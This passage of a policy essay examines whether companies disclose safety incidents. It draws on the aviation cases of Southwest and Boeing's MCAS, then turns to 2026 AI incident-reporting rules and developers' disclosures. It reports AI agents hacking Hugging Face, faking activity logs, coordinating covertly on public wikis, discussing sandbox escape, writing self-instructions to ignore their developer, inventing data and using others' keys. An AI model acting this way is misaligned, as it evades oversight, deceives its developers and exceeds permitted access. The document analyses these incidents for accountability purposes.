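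A count of close calls can serve as a warning even if it isn't exact. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators later found that helicopters and planes had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years. As of March 2025, the FAA had not said who in the agency had seen this data, according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025).

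### Airlines that report themselves

The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program also lets an airline avoid a fine if it discovers that it has broken a safety rule and reports the violation before the agency finds out. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the airline must stop it immediately and agree on a lasting solution. The FAA knows which airline made the disclosure but generally keeps it from the public.

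Under the second section's rule for a single incident, this makes disclosure less harmful to the airline by removing the fine and limiting the publicity. An airline still has reasons to hesitate. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA may refuse the deal, and even shut a company down, if it thinks the violation raises doubts about the company's fitness to operate. *Proliferation of voluntarily-submitted safety information*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, adds that the FAA uses disclosures to decide which airlines to inspect more closely.

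#### Southwest's missed inspections

In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA through this programme that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 of its planes. It had flown them on almost 60,000 flights since the inspections were due. The airline should have grounded the planes at once, but it flew them on another 1,451 flights over about a week, and an FAA supervisor who knew about the missed inspections allowed it. When Southwest inspected the planes, it found cracks in six.

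The supervisor had encouraged Southwest to use the programme, which would have spared it a fine. The airline's manager for regulatory compliance had worked for the same supervisor at the FAA. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA office had become too close to Southwest and had let it disclose repeated violations without making sure it fixed the causes.

Two FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected and eventually took their concerns outside the office. In March 2008 the FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million, and the two inspectors testified to Congress the following month. Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

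Southwest told the FAA about the missed inspections, and the public learned about them a year later. That is consistent with Southwest fearing publicity more than a friendly regulator, but it had no duty to make a public announcement. A simpler explanation for its decision to keep flying the 46 planes is that grounding them would have cost a lot of money.

The case also shows a weakness in forgiving companies that confess. If confessing carries no penalty and the regulator doesn't check that the violation has stopped, a company can break the same rule again and disclose it again. Under Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, a company that confesses still pays some penalty.

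### What Boeing left out

Boeing's 737 MAX contained software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it to work only at high speed, then extended it to low speeds. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, noticed the change in a simulator. Forkner's job included explaining the plane to the FAA officials who decided what training its pilots would need. He wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but Boeing's technical pilots did not correct what they had told the FAA.

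The FAA officials therefore left MCAS out of their report on training, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. Faulty sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines plane in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

As with TWA 514, another crew had survived the same problem shortly before the first crash. They flew the same Lion Air plane the day before and cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down. Their written report left out that step and one of the most serious warnings they had received. Mechanics worked on the plane and returned it to service. It is not clear that the crew meant to hide anything, and they could not have named the cause because Boeing hadn't told pilots about MCAS.

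Boeing also discovered in 2017 that a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed didn't work on most MAX planes. It decided that the fault didn't affect safety, planned to fix it in a later update, and told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. The company has said that its senior leaders didn't know about the fault before the crash. If so, the problem was partly that staff hadn't reported it to them.

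#### Why Boeing kept quiet about MCAS

Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep pilots' training short. It wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed any. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and more training.

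This evidence suggests that Boeing stayed silent because of what a regulator's decision could cost it. The evidence contains little about embarrassment, and in 2016 there had been no accident to be embarrassed about. MCAS might well have alarmed the public more than the need for simulator training, but nobody at Boeing is known to have given that as the reason for silence.

Boeing had access to a disclosure programme like the one for airlines, described in the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016), which is dated six weeks before Forkner's message. But the programme is for companies that appear to have broken a regulation, and an outdated description of some software may not have qualified. More importantly, immunity from a fine would not have helped Boeing avoid the simulator training.

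#### How the prosecution ended

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million was a criminal fine, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the agreement. They said senior managers had not been involved in the misconduct. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022.

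In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off another MAX in flight, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms that December. The Department of Justice then agreed not to prosecute in exchange for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, despite criticising the new agreement and hearing objections from victims' families.

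The company therefore avoided a conviction. The crashes cost Boeing far more than the fines did, because regulators around the world grounded the MAX for well over a year. A manager deciding in 2016 whether to correct the FAA's information would have had to weigh the possibility of such losses against the more certain cost of extra training.

### Would confidentiality work for AI developers?

People who want confidential reporting of AI incidents often point to aviation. The neutral third party that Brundage and colleagues proposed would play much the same role as NASA does in aviation. Dixon and Frase also draw lessons from transport, but they emphasise its independent boards, which investigate the causes of accidents whether or not a company wants them to.

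NASA's system works well for people who could lose their licence or job over a mistake. NASA states that its reports come from individuals and "not business entities". A company that reports an AI incident faces a different risk, because customers who read about the incident may leave even if the company is immune from fines.

The aviation industry seems to have cared about publicity for companies as well as punishment for pilots. Before the main aviation organisations agreed to support NASA's system, they asked the FAA to remove the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft from the database, and the FAA agreed. Airlines now send NASA more than 100,000 of their employees' reports a year. They might be less willing to do so if the public could see which airline each report came from.

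These reports mostly describe mistakes by individual employees, or hazards such as a confusing instruction from a controller, for which the airline may not be to blame. They are weak evidence that a company would voluntarily report a serious failing of its own. Southwest disclosed such a failing to the FAA, which kept disclosures confidential and waived fines. But Boeing didn't tell the FAA how MCAS had changed, and it waited more than a year to tell the agency that the cockpit alert didn't work.

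The closest match to a pilot at an AI developer is an employee. Suppose an engineer forgets to disconnect a test from the internet, and an AI agent gets into another company's server. The engineer may worry about being fired, and a promise of immunity and confidentiality could persuade them to report the incident. If the executives already know about it and are worried about losing customers, protecting the engineer gives the executives no reason to disclose it, although it makes someone else more likely to do so.

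## What must AI developers report today, and what have they promised?

Frontier AI developers' legal duties to report are newer than those of device manufacturers and self-driving car companies. The first American law of this kind, California's SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The EU has rules for the most capable models, and in October 2026 the White House told AI companies to report incidents immediately. OpenAI has also set deadlines for itself.

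The table compares the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Is it public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority | No, apart from yearly anonymous totals | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
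| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for a breach, 15 for harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | No | Fines under the AI Act |
| White House demand | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately | Federal officials | Not specified | None stated |
| OpenAI's own policy | Misalignment that its reviewers decide to disclose | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | The public | Yes | None |

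### The American state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
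4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

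Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents identically. The laws differ in other ways. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the agreed terms gave developers 72 hours to report and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But a shorter deadline and larger fines don't widen the range of incidents a company must report. Arnold and Llerena also object that if a law covers only deaths and enormous damage, the government will usually have heard about the incident anyway.

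A developer's incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) needs only the date, a brief description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved a model in use inside the company. The Cal OES web page for filing these reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, also accepts confidential reports from the public. Cal OES must send anonymous totals to the legislature and the governor every year, starting on 1 January 2027.

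#### Which models the law covers

California requires reports only about frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used no more than that, which suggests that the rule leaves out many models (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In a discussion of these figures on the forum LessWrong, a commenter said that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

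If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control and injured someone, California would encourage but not require the developer to report the incident, because the model falls below the threshold for a frontier model in SB 53. The state must review the definition of a frontier model every year, so it could lower the threshold. The governor's office has defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated. But the required review covers only which models and companies the law applies to, not which incidents they must report.

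#### Would the penalty make a company report?

The fine is small for companies of this size. In the second section's example, a company with a 15% chance of being caught saved $3 million by hiding the larger incident. A $1 million fine for not reporting would raise the expected cost of hiding it by only $150,000, so the company would still hide it.

Confidentiality may do more to encourage reporting. In the example, reporting meant telling the public, but California exempts these reports from its public-records law. A company that fears only publicity therefore has much less to lose by filing one. Officials can still pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

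SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could be fined for describing an incident misleadingly even if it had no duty to mention the incident. The exception would probably protect an honest mistake, which is what Anthropic says it made in July when it called its models' intrusions mainly an operational failure. But a cautious lawyer might still think it safer to say nothing.

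### Did the Hugging Face breach count?

Arnold and Llerena applied the four categories to the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted its role. The first three require kinds of actual harm that didn't happen, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. That leaves the fourth, which has three parts, all of which an incident must satisfy.

**Deception.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving the company. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might just have used every means available to solve the task, since nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Later evidence makes deception more likely. Mission Local reports that, according to METR's August review, the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

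The breach happened during a test, but it arguably still meets the requirement of occurring outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and did not set out to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest part to satisfy. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, and about 700 agents carried one out. However, a theft of test answers is far less serious than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena also note that most improvements in AI increase the possible harm to some extent, so an increase in capability can't be enough by itself.

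California officials decided that the breach wasn't reportable. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". The reviewers hadn't yet published their findings about the faked logs, and those findings might have changed the decision. But in a statement Mission Local published in September, the office gave no sign of changing its decision and said the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

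Arnold and Llerena see a circular problem in the fourth category. A developer has to investigate whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk increased before it knows if it must report, but reporting is meant to give the government that kind of information. The developer makes the first judgement, so officials may never hear about the cases it leaves out.

The high threshold also makes compliance hard to check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the state receives no reports, it can't tell why. Its first annual report could truthfully show no critical safety incidents in 2026, even though the Hugging Face breach happened that year.

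Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after OpenAI and other companies opposed it. Wiener is running for Congress and has an interest in defending his own bill, but it did have broader safety requirements, including annual outside audits.

#### The changes OpenAI asked for

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

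OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The table applies that definition to incidents from 2026.

| Incident | Would OpenAI's definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Yes |
| Anthropic's intrusions into other organisations | Probably, since the models stole credentials and reached private data |
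| Messages on DseWiki | Probably not, because the wiki was public |
| Incomplete visa applications | No, because the model used a public form |
| False tip to the police | No |
| Missing bioweapon filters | No |

The proposal would therefore have covered the breach that OpenAI had already admitted, but probably not the German wiki, which Reuters revealed two weeks later. This doesn't show that OpenAI chose the wording to exclude the wiki, because theft of confidential data is an obvious thing for a law to cover and the company had just spent a month dealing with a case of it.

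The legislature had only days left in its session, and there is no sign that the changes passed. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as something California needed to do.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Act therefore covers many models that are too small for SB 53.

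Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code adds the deadlines in the first table, which are counted from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the whole code, and that the code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025.

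The Hugging Face breach fits the European category of a serious cybersecurity breach better than it fits anything in SB 53. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI had already discovered on 5 July that its agents had taken over a company server. If that takeover was itself a serious breach, a report would have been due by 10 July, the day before agents began breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the takeover didn't qualify because the damage was still confined to its own systems.

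The Next Web accepts that the dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either of the European categories. But it points out that OpenAI was wrong to suggest it had no reporting standard, since it had signed one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also has a section on critical safety incidents that covers investigation and external reporting. OpenAI had a standard for security breaches and serious harm, but not for misalignment that caused neither.

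OpenAI sent the Commission a report about the wiki at some point. If the code didn't require that report, OpenAI told the Commission more than it had to.

Another part of the AI Act covers systems used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Their providers will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, but the EU has postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They would cover systems like the credit-scoring model in the first section.

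### The White House's demand

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded the next day by demanding that companies across the industry disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) was the first report of the demand. The task force described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). But the task force's statement mentioned no penalties or means of enforcement.

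The demand is much broader than the state laws. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes it as covering any instance of rogue behaviour. The wiki messages, the visa forms and the false police tip would all seem to qualify. Because "rogue behaviour" has no agreed definition, thousands of trivial cases might also qualify, such as an agent opening a file it was told to leave alone.

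It is also unclear whether the demand is legally binding. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so a company that ignored the task force might not be breaking any law. It might still have reason to comply, since the federal government can put pressure on a company in other ways. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

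The task force held its first formal meeting in mid-October. According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. A day later, three federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency) published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, including incidents during training.

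California could penalize developers for failing to follow the new federal process, even if it is voluntary, but only if they had chosen to follow it. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules or guidance in place of its own if they are at least roughly as strict. A developer that opts for the federal version then breaks California law if it doesn't comply.

#### From warnings to leniency

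In November the task force apparently changed its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials reportedly worried that the existing enforcement approach was discouraging companies from sharing information. These details need confirmation because Emergent is a software company and its article is inconsistent about the date of the meeting.

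If the report is right, companies that come forward will have less to fear from regulators, but they will still face private lawsuits and bad publicity. A sharp rise in incident reports would then suggest that fear of regulators had been holding companies back. This evidence would be far from conclusive, because Michael's new reporting process may start in the same period and make reporting easier.

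The Department of Justice took a similarly cautious position in a memo on 3 December. It promised to prosecute crimes involving AI but said it would not act as a "general regulator" of the technology, according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. The memo also cites a September White House accord under which companies are expected to detect problems quickly and fix them. Emergent describes the accord as non-binding and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia as signatories.

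Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that, almost two months after the White House's demand, companies were still largely deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

### What OpenAI has promised

On 16 September, twelve days after Reuters revealed the German wiki, OpenAI published the disclosure policy it had promised. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works:

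1. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment.
2. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and decide how much investigation it needs.
3. If it is ready for disclosure, OpenAI publishes it within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI has 12.
4. If it needs a larger investigation, publication takes longer. OpenAI expects this to apply mainly to complex cases involving other organisations.

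OpenAI says it will favour transparency even when it isn't sure how significant an incident is. It may publish a short notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who disagree with the reviewers' decision not to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders.

The policy covers events that the law leaves out, and OpenAI promises in it to tell the public as well as officials. A deadline of six business days is also shorter than California's 15 days. But the deadlines would probably not have applied to the two most embarrassing incidents of the summer. Neither Hugging Face nor DseWiki belonged to OpenAI, so it could have put both cases on the slow track. A longer wait can be justified in such cases because the victim may need time to fix its systems, but these are also the cases outsiders most need to know about.

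Senior leaders also have the final say. Appealing to them helps when a junior reviewer has buried a case, but much less when the leaders themselves want to stay silent, as may have happened with the wiki.

#### The first six reports

OpenAI published six incidents along with the policy:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself, in summaries of its own work, to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
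- During training, models tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for other people's exposed passwords and access keys, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.
- Models twice uploaded data or an image to public websites without asking the user.
- Models in supposedly separate training exercises used an internal server to swap requests and answers.
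- Agents uploaded a workbook to public websites so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions were to use only local files.

Outsiders would have found it almost impossible to discover most of these, so publishing them is some evidence of candour. But the earliest happened in October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. The company was also under great pressure to show that it had changed, and none of the six was as serious as the Hugging Face breach. At least one was already partly known, since OpenAI had described agents' message boards in August.

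The first of the six also shows how little SB 53 covers. A model that generates instructions to itself to ignore its developer comes close to the law's fourth category, which covers deceiving the developer to escape its control. But OpenAI would have had to report this behavior only if it also showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the 27 strange summaries probably didn't.

#### Can anyone enforce the promise?

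SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them if they don't follow it. A company can make a reporting promise enforceable in California by putting it in that framework. A promise in a separate policy or blog post isn't enforceable in the same way, although it is still illegal for the company to mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The difference gives companies a reason to keep their firmest promises out of the framework or to word them vaguely.

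OpenAI has described its policy as voluntary. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards, and that OpenAI hoped its policy would inform one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published comparable deadlines. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed more of its own incidents than OpenAI did, but it decided case by case when to disclose them.

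### Which silences were lawful?

The table shows how the state and European rules apply to the main periods in which developers kept quiet. It omits the White House's demand because that came after all these periods had ended.

| Developer and incident | Period of silence | Did an AI law require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents using a message board and reaching the internet | From late May | Apparently not |
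| OpenAI: agents' takeover of a company server | 5–21 July | Not in California; possibly to the EU by 10 July |
| OpenAI: DseWiki | Until 4 September | Not in California; probably not in the EU |
| OpenAI: the six incidents in its first reports | From October 2025 to 16 September | Probably not |
| Anthropic: its first three intrusions | 24–30 July | Not in California; possibly to the EU by 29 July |
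| Anthropic: missing bioweapon filters | April to 14 August | Apparently not |

These deadlines, like the one for Tesla's crash reports, start when a company learns of an incident, so the table counts Anthropic's silence about its three intrusions only from 24 July.

If Anthropic had promised the missing filters in its safety framework, it might have broken SB 53 by not having them. But the law doesn't require developers to report failures to follow their own frameworks, so Anthropic could still have kept quiet.

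Even the possible European duties would only have required developers to tell officials in confidence, so these laws left every developer in the table free to say nothing to the public. OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to speak publicly are therefore better evidence of what they thought was in their interest, as is OpenAI's silence about the wiki. OpenAI's explanation that it had no clear standard is largely accurate. But the lack of a standard only allowed it to stay silent and doesn't explain why people at the company preferred to.

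Liability might explain why a developer hides an incident, because a company with no duty to report an incident can still face legal trouble over it. Fifteen states have demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face hack be preserved, and California's attorney general is investigating a breach that state officials say OpenAI never had to report.

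## Can incidents come to light if the company says nothing?

If a developer says nothing, discovery depends mostly on other people. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, says that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into and the developers themselves. Some employees also talked to journalists.

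### What victims can see

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions and reconstruct the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days. But in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it did not know which model had powered the attack. It thought the attacker might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its rules, or used one that anyone can download and run.

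Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence within the next four days, so it might have identified the developer without OpenAI's help. Few victims are as well equipped to investigate. The commercial models Hugging Face first tried refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from a hacker, so it had to run another model on its own computers.

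The moderator of DseWiki, the German site that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, also noticed something wrong. According to Willison, the moderator treated the agents' posts as spam and deleted them. That was a reasonable response to thousands of strange links, and it gave nobody a reason to suspect an AI developer. The organisations that Anthropic reached after its models broke into their systems had noticed nothing.

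Even a victim that knows what happened may keep quiet, since a break-in can embarrass the victim too. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the owners of several other sites where investigators found agents' messages didn't reply to Reuters. Five days after the story about DseWiki broke, Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told the reporters that OpenAI had not contacted him.

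### How outsiders traced the agents

The Nightingale collective, the researchers who found the messages on DseWiki, had no tip from inside OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, they wondered whether other agents had left traces on the internet. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website might let a visitor with read-only access leave text. Its answer included early wikis, among other things, and named the software that DseWiki uses. The researchers searched sites of that kind and found the messages in late August.

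They then had to work out whose agents had written them. The table shows the main evidence, including the text-matching that investigators later used to find more sites.

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| About half the accounts had names like "OAIResearchMar26" | The agents associated themselves with OpenAI | An agent, or a person posing as one, can choose any name |
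| About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service | The agents ran on servers of a kind OpenAI sometimes uses | Azure has many other customers |
| Repeated visits from addresses linked to OpenAI | Staff knew about the site | Staff might visit a site that another company's agents had used |
| The same unusual text appeared on other sites at about the same time | The same group of agents used those sites | It doesn't identify the company, and people can copy text once it is public |

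No single piece of this evidence would be conclusive, but together it makes a strong case. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, so OpenAI's staff had little other reason to visit it repeatedly. OpenAI's acknowledgement the next day confirmed that the researchers had identified the right company.

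According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the agents used 3,700 different names, and the researchers acknowledged gaps in their understanding of what the agents had done. Public messages show what an agent wrote, but not what instructions it had received or whether an employee was watching.

#### More sites within days

The researchers published their data, which made the next discoveries much easier. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had given the data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how a group of volunteers, the Swarmchasers, traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

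Reuters reviewed the work of six investigators or groups. Those it spoke to agreed that the agents had used more than 10 additional sites, but one counted 18 and the Nightingale group counted 23. Many of the investigators matched text or account names, or looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Reuters couldn't verify every site.

Investigators also found evidence in a public log. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. These requests left the agents' queries for FBI crime statistics in the university's public traffic log, along with someone else's access key. The statistics were public, but the agents had used other people's keys to get past limits on automated access.

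The evidence for these other sites is weaker than for DseWiki. Axios reported that most of the volunteers' finds were small, that much of the evidence had not been independently confirmed, and that the volunteers had not traced most of the sites to any company. Many of the links to OpenAI also depend on similarities with DseWiki. Matching text can show that the same agents probably visited two sites, but once the original messages were public, anyone could have copied them. Messages reliably dated before September are therefore much better evidence than later ones.

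### Would labels help?

GovAI recommends that governments require more reliable ways of attributing agents to their developers. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, ChatGPT already identifies itself to websites by sending a short text label with its requests, and OpenAI publishes the internet addresses that the requests come from. Anyone can copy the label, but the address is much harder to fake.

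If OpenAI had published the addresses its agents used in training and testing, DseWiki's moderator could have looked them up in June and complained to the company. A public list would also make it harder for developers to deny responsibility, and would protect them from false accusations.

Labels would help least with the most worrying agents. The agents on DseWiki discussed using Tor, a network that hides a visitor's address. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked through many short-lived computing environments and directed the attack through public services. An investigator would probably need the developer's own records of its agents' actions to trace such an attack. Labels also can't alert victims who never check their logs.

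### What employees can reveal

Employees can reveal incidents that outsiders can't see, but they can lose a lot by speaking up. In 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million in shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. William Saunders, another former employee, told a Senate committee that people who signed also had to keep the agreement secret.

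These agreements are unusually direct evidence of concern for reputation, because a ban on criticism covers even opinions that reveal no trade secrets. But they applied to criticism in general, so they don't show that OpenAI was trying to hide any particular incident. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company had illegally restricted its staff from speaking out, AP reported. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, no outcome has become public.

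#### California's protections

SB 53 prohibits developers from using contracts or policies to stop employees disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) explains. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out who can use the protections:

- Any employee can report a suspected violation of the law, including a failure to report a critical safety incident.
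- Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.
- Contractors get neither protection, although developers often use them to test models for safety.

Large developers must also give the second group an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and report those concerns to the board every quarter. A company that retaliates faces a fine of only $10,000, but the employee can also sue.

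An OpenAI engineer who had told California's attorney general about the Hugging Face breach in July would probably have been protected, even though the state later decided that OpenAI didn't have to report it. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. An engineer who reported the messages on DseWiki would have had a weaker case, because the messages broke no obvious reporting rule and were far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

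SB 53's protections cover reports to officials and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. The law therefore does little to protect the people who told Reuters that OpenAI had kept quiet about DseWiki.

An earlier draft of SB 53 also covered contractors and board members. San Francisco Public Press reports that lawmakers narrowed the bill in September 2025, shortly before it passed. Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had urged lawmakers to consider the public-relations and economic harm that whistleblowers could cause. His account is second-hand, and the companies also raised trade secrets, but it suggests that reputation was one of their concerns. By contrast, federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors and employees who report safety hazards, even if no one has broken the law.

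#### Federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. That threshold is much lower than California's. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with similar protections that would also cover contractors. A draft House bill also has a section on whistleblowers. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

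It is hard to tell whether anyone has used California's protections. In February 2026, an outside watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputes the accusation, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. If an employee had reported the same thing in confidence, the public might never have learned of it.

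Employees have been talking to the press. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If that account is right, employees knew about the problem, and executives dismissed their warnings more because of deadlines than embarrassment.

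### What public databases add

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor help people find patterns among known incidents, but they rarely reveal new ones. Because both rely mostly on news coverage, they could hardly have listed the messages on DseWiki before Reuters reported them.

Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies would contribute their own cases. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor concludes that this hasn't happened as planned, mainly because companies fear that lawyers could use written accounts of harm against them. Many companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

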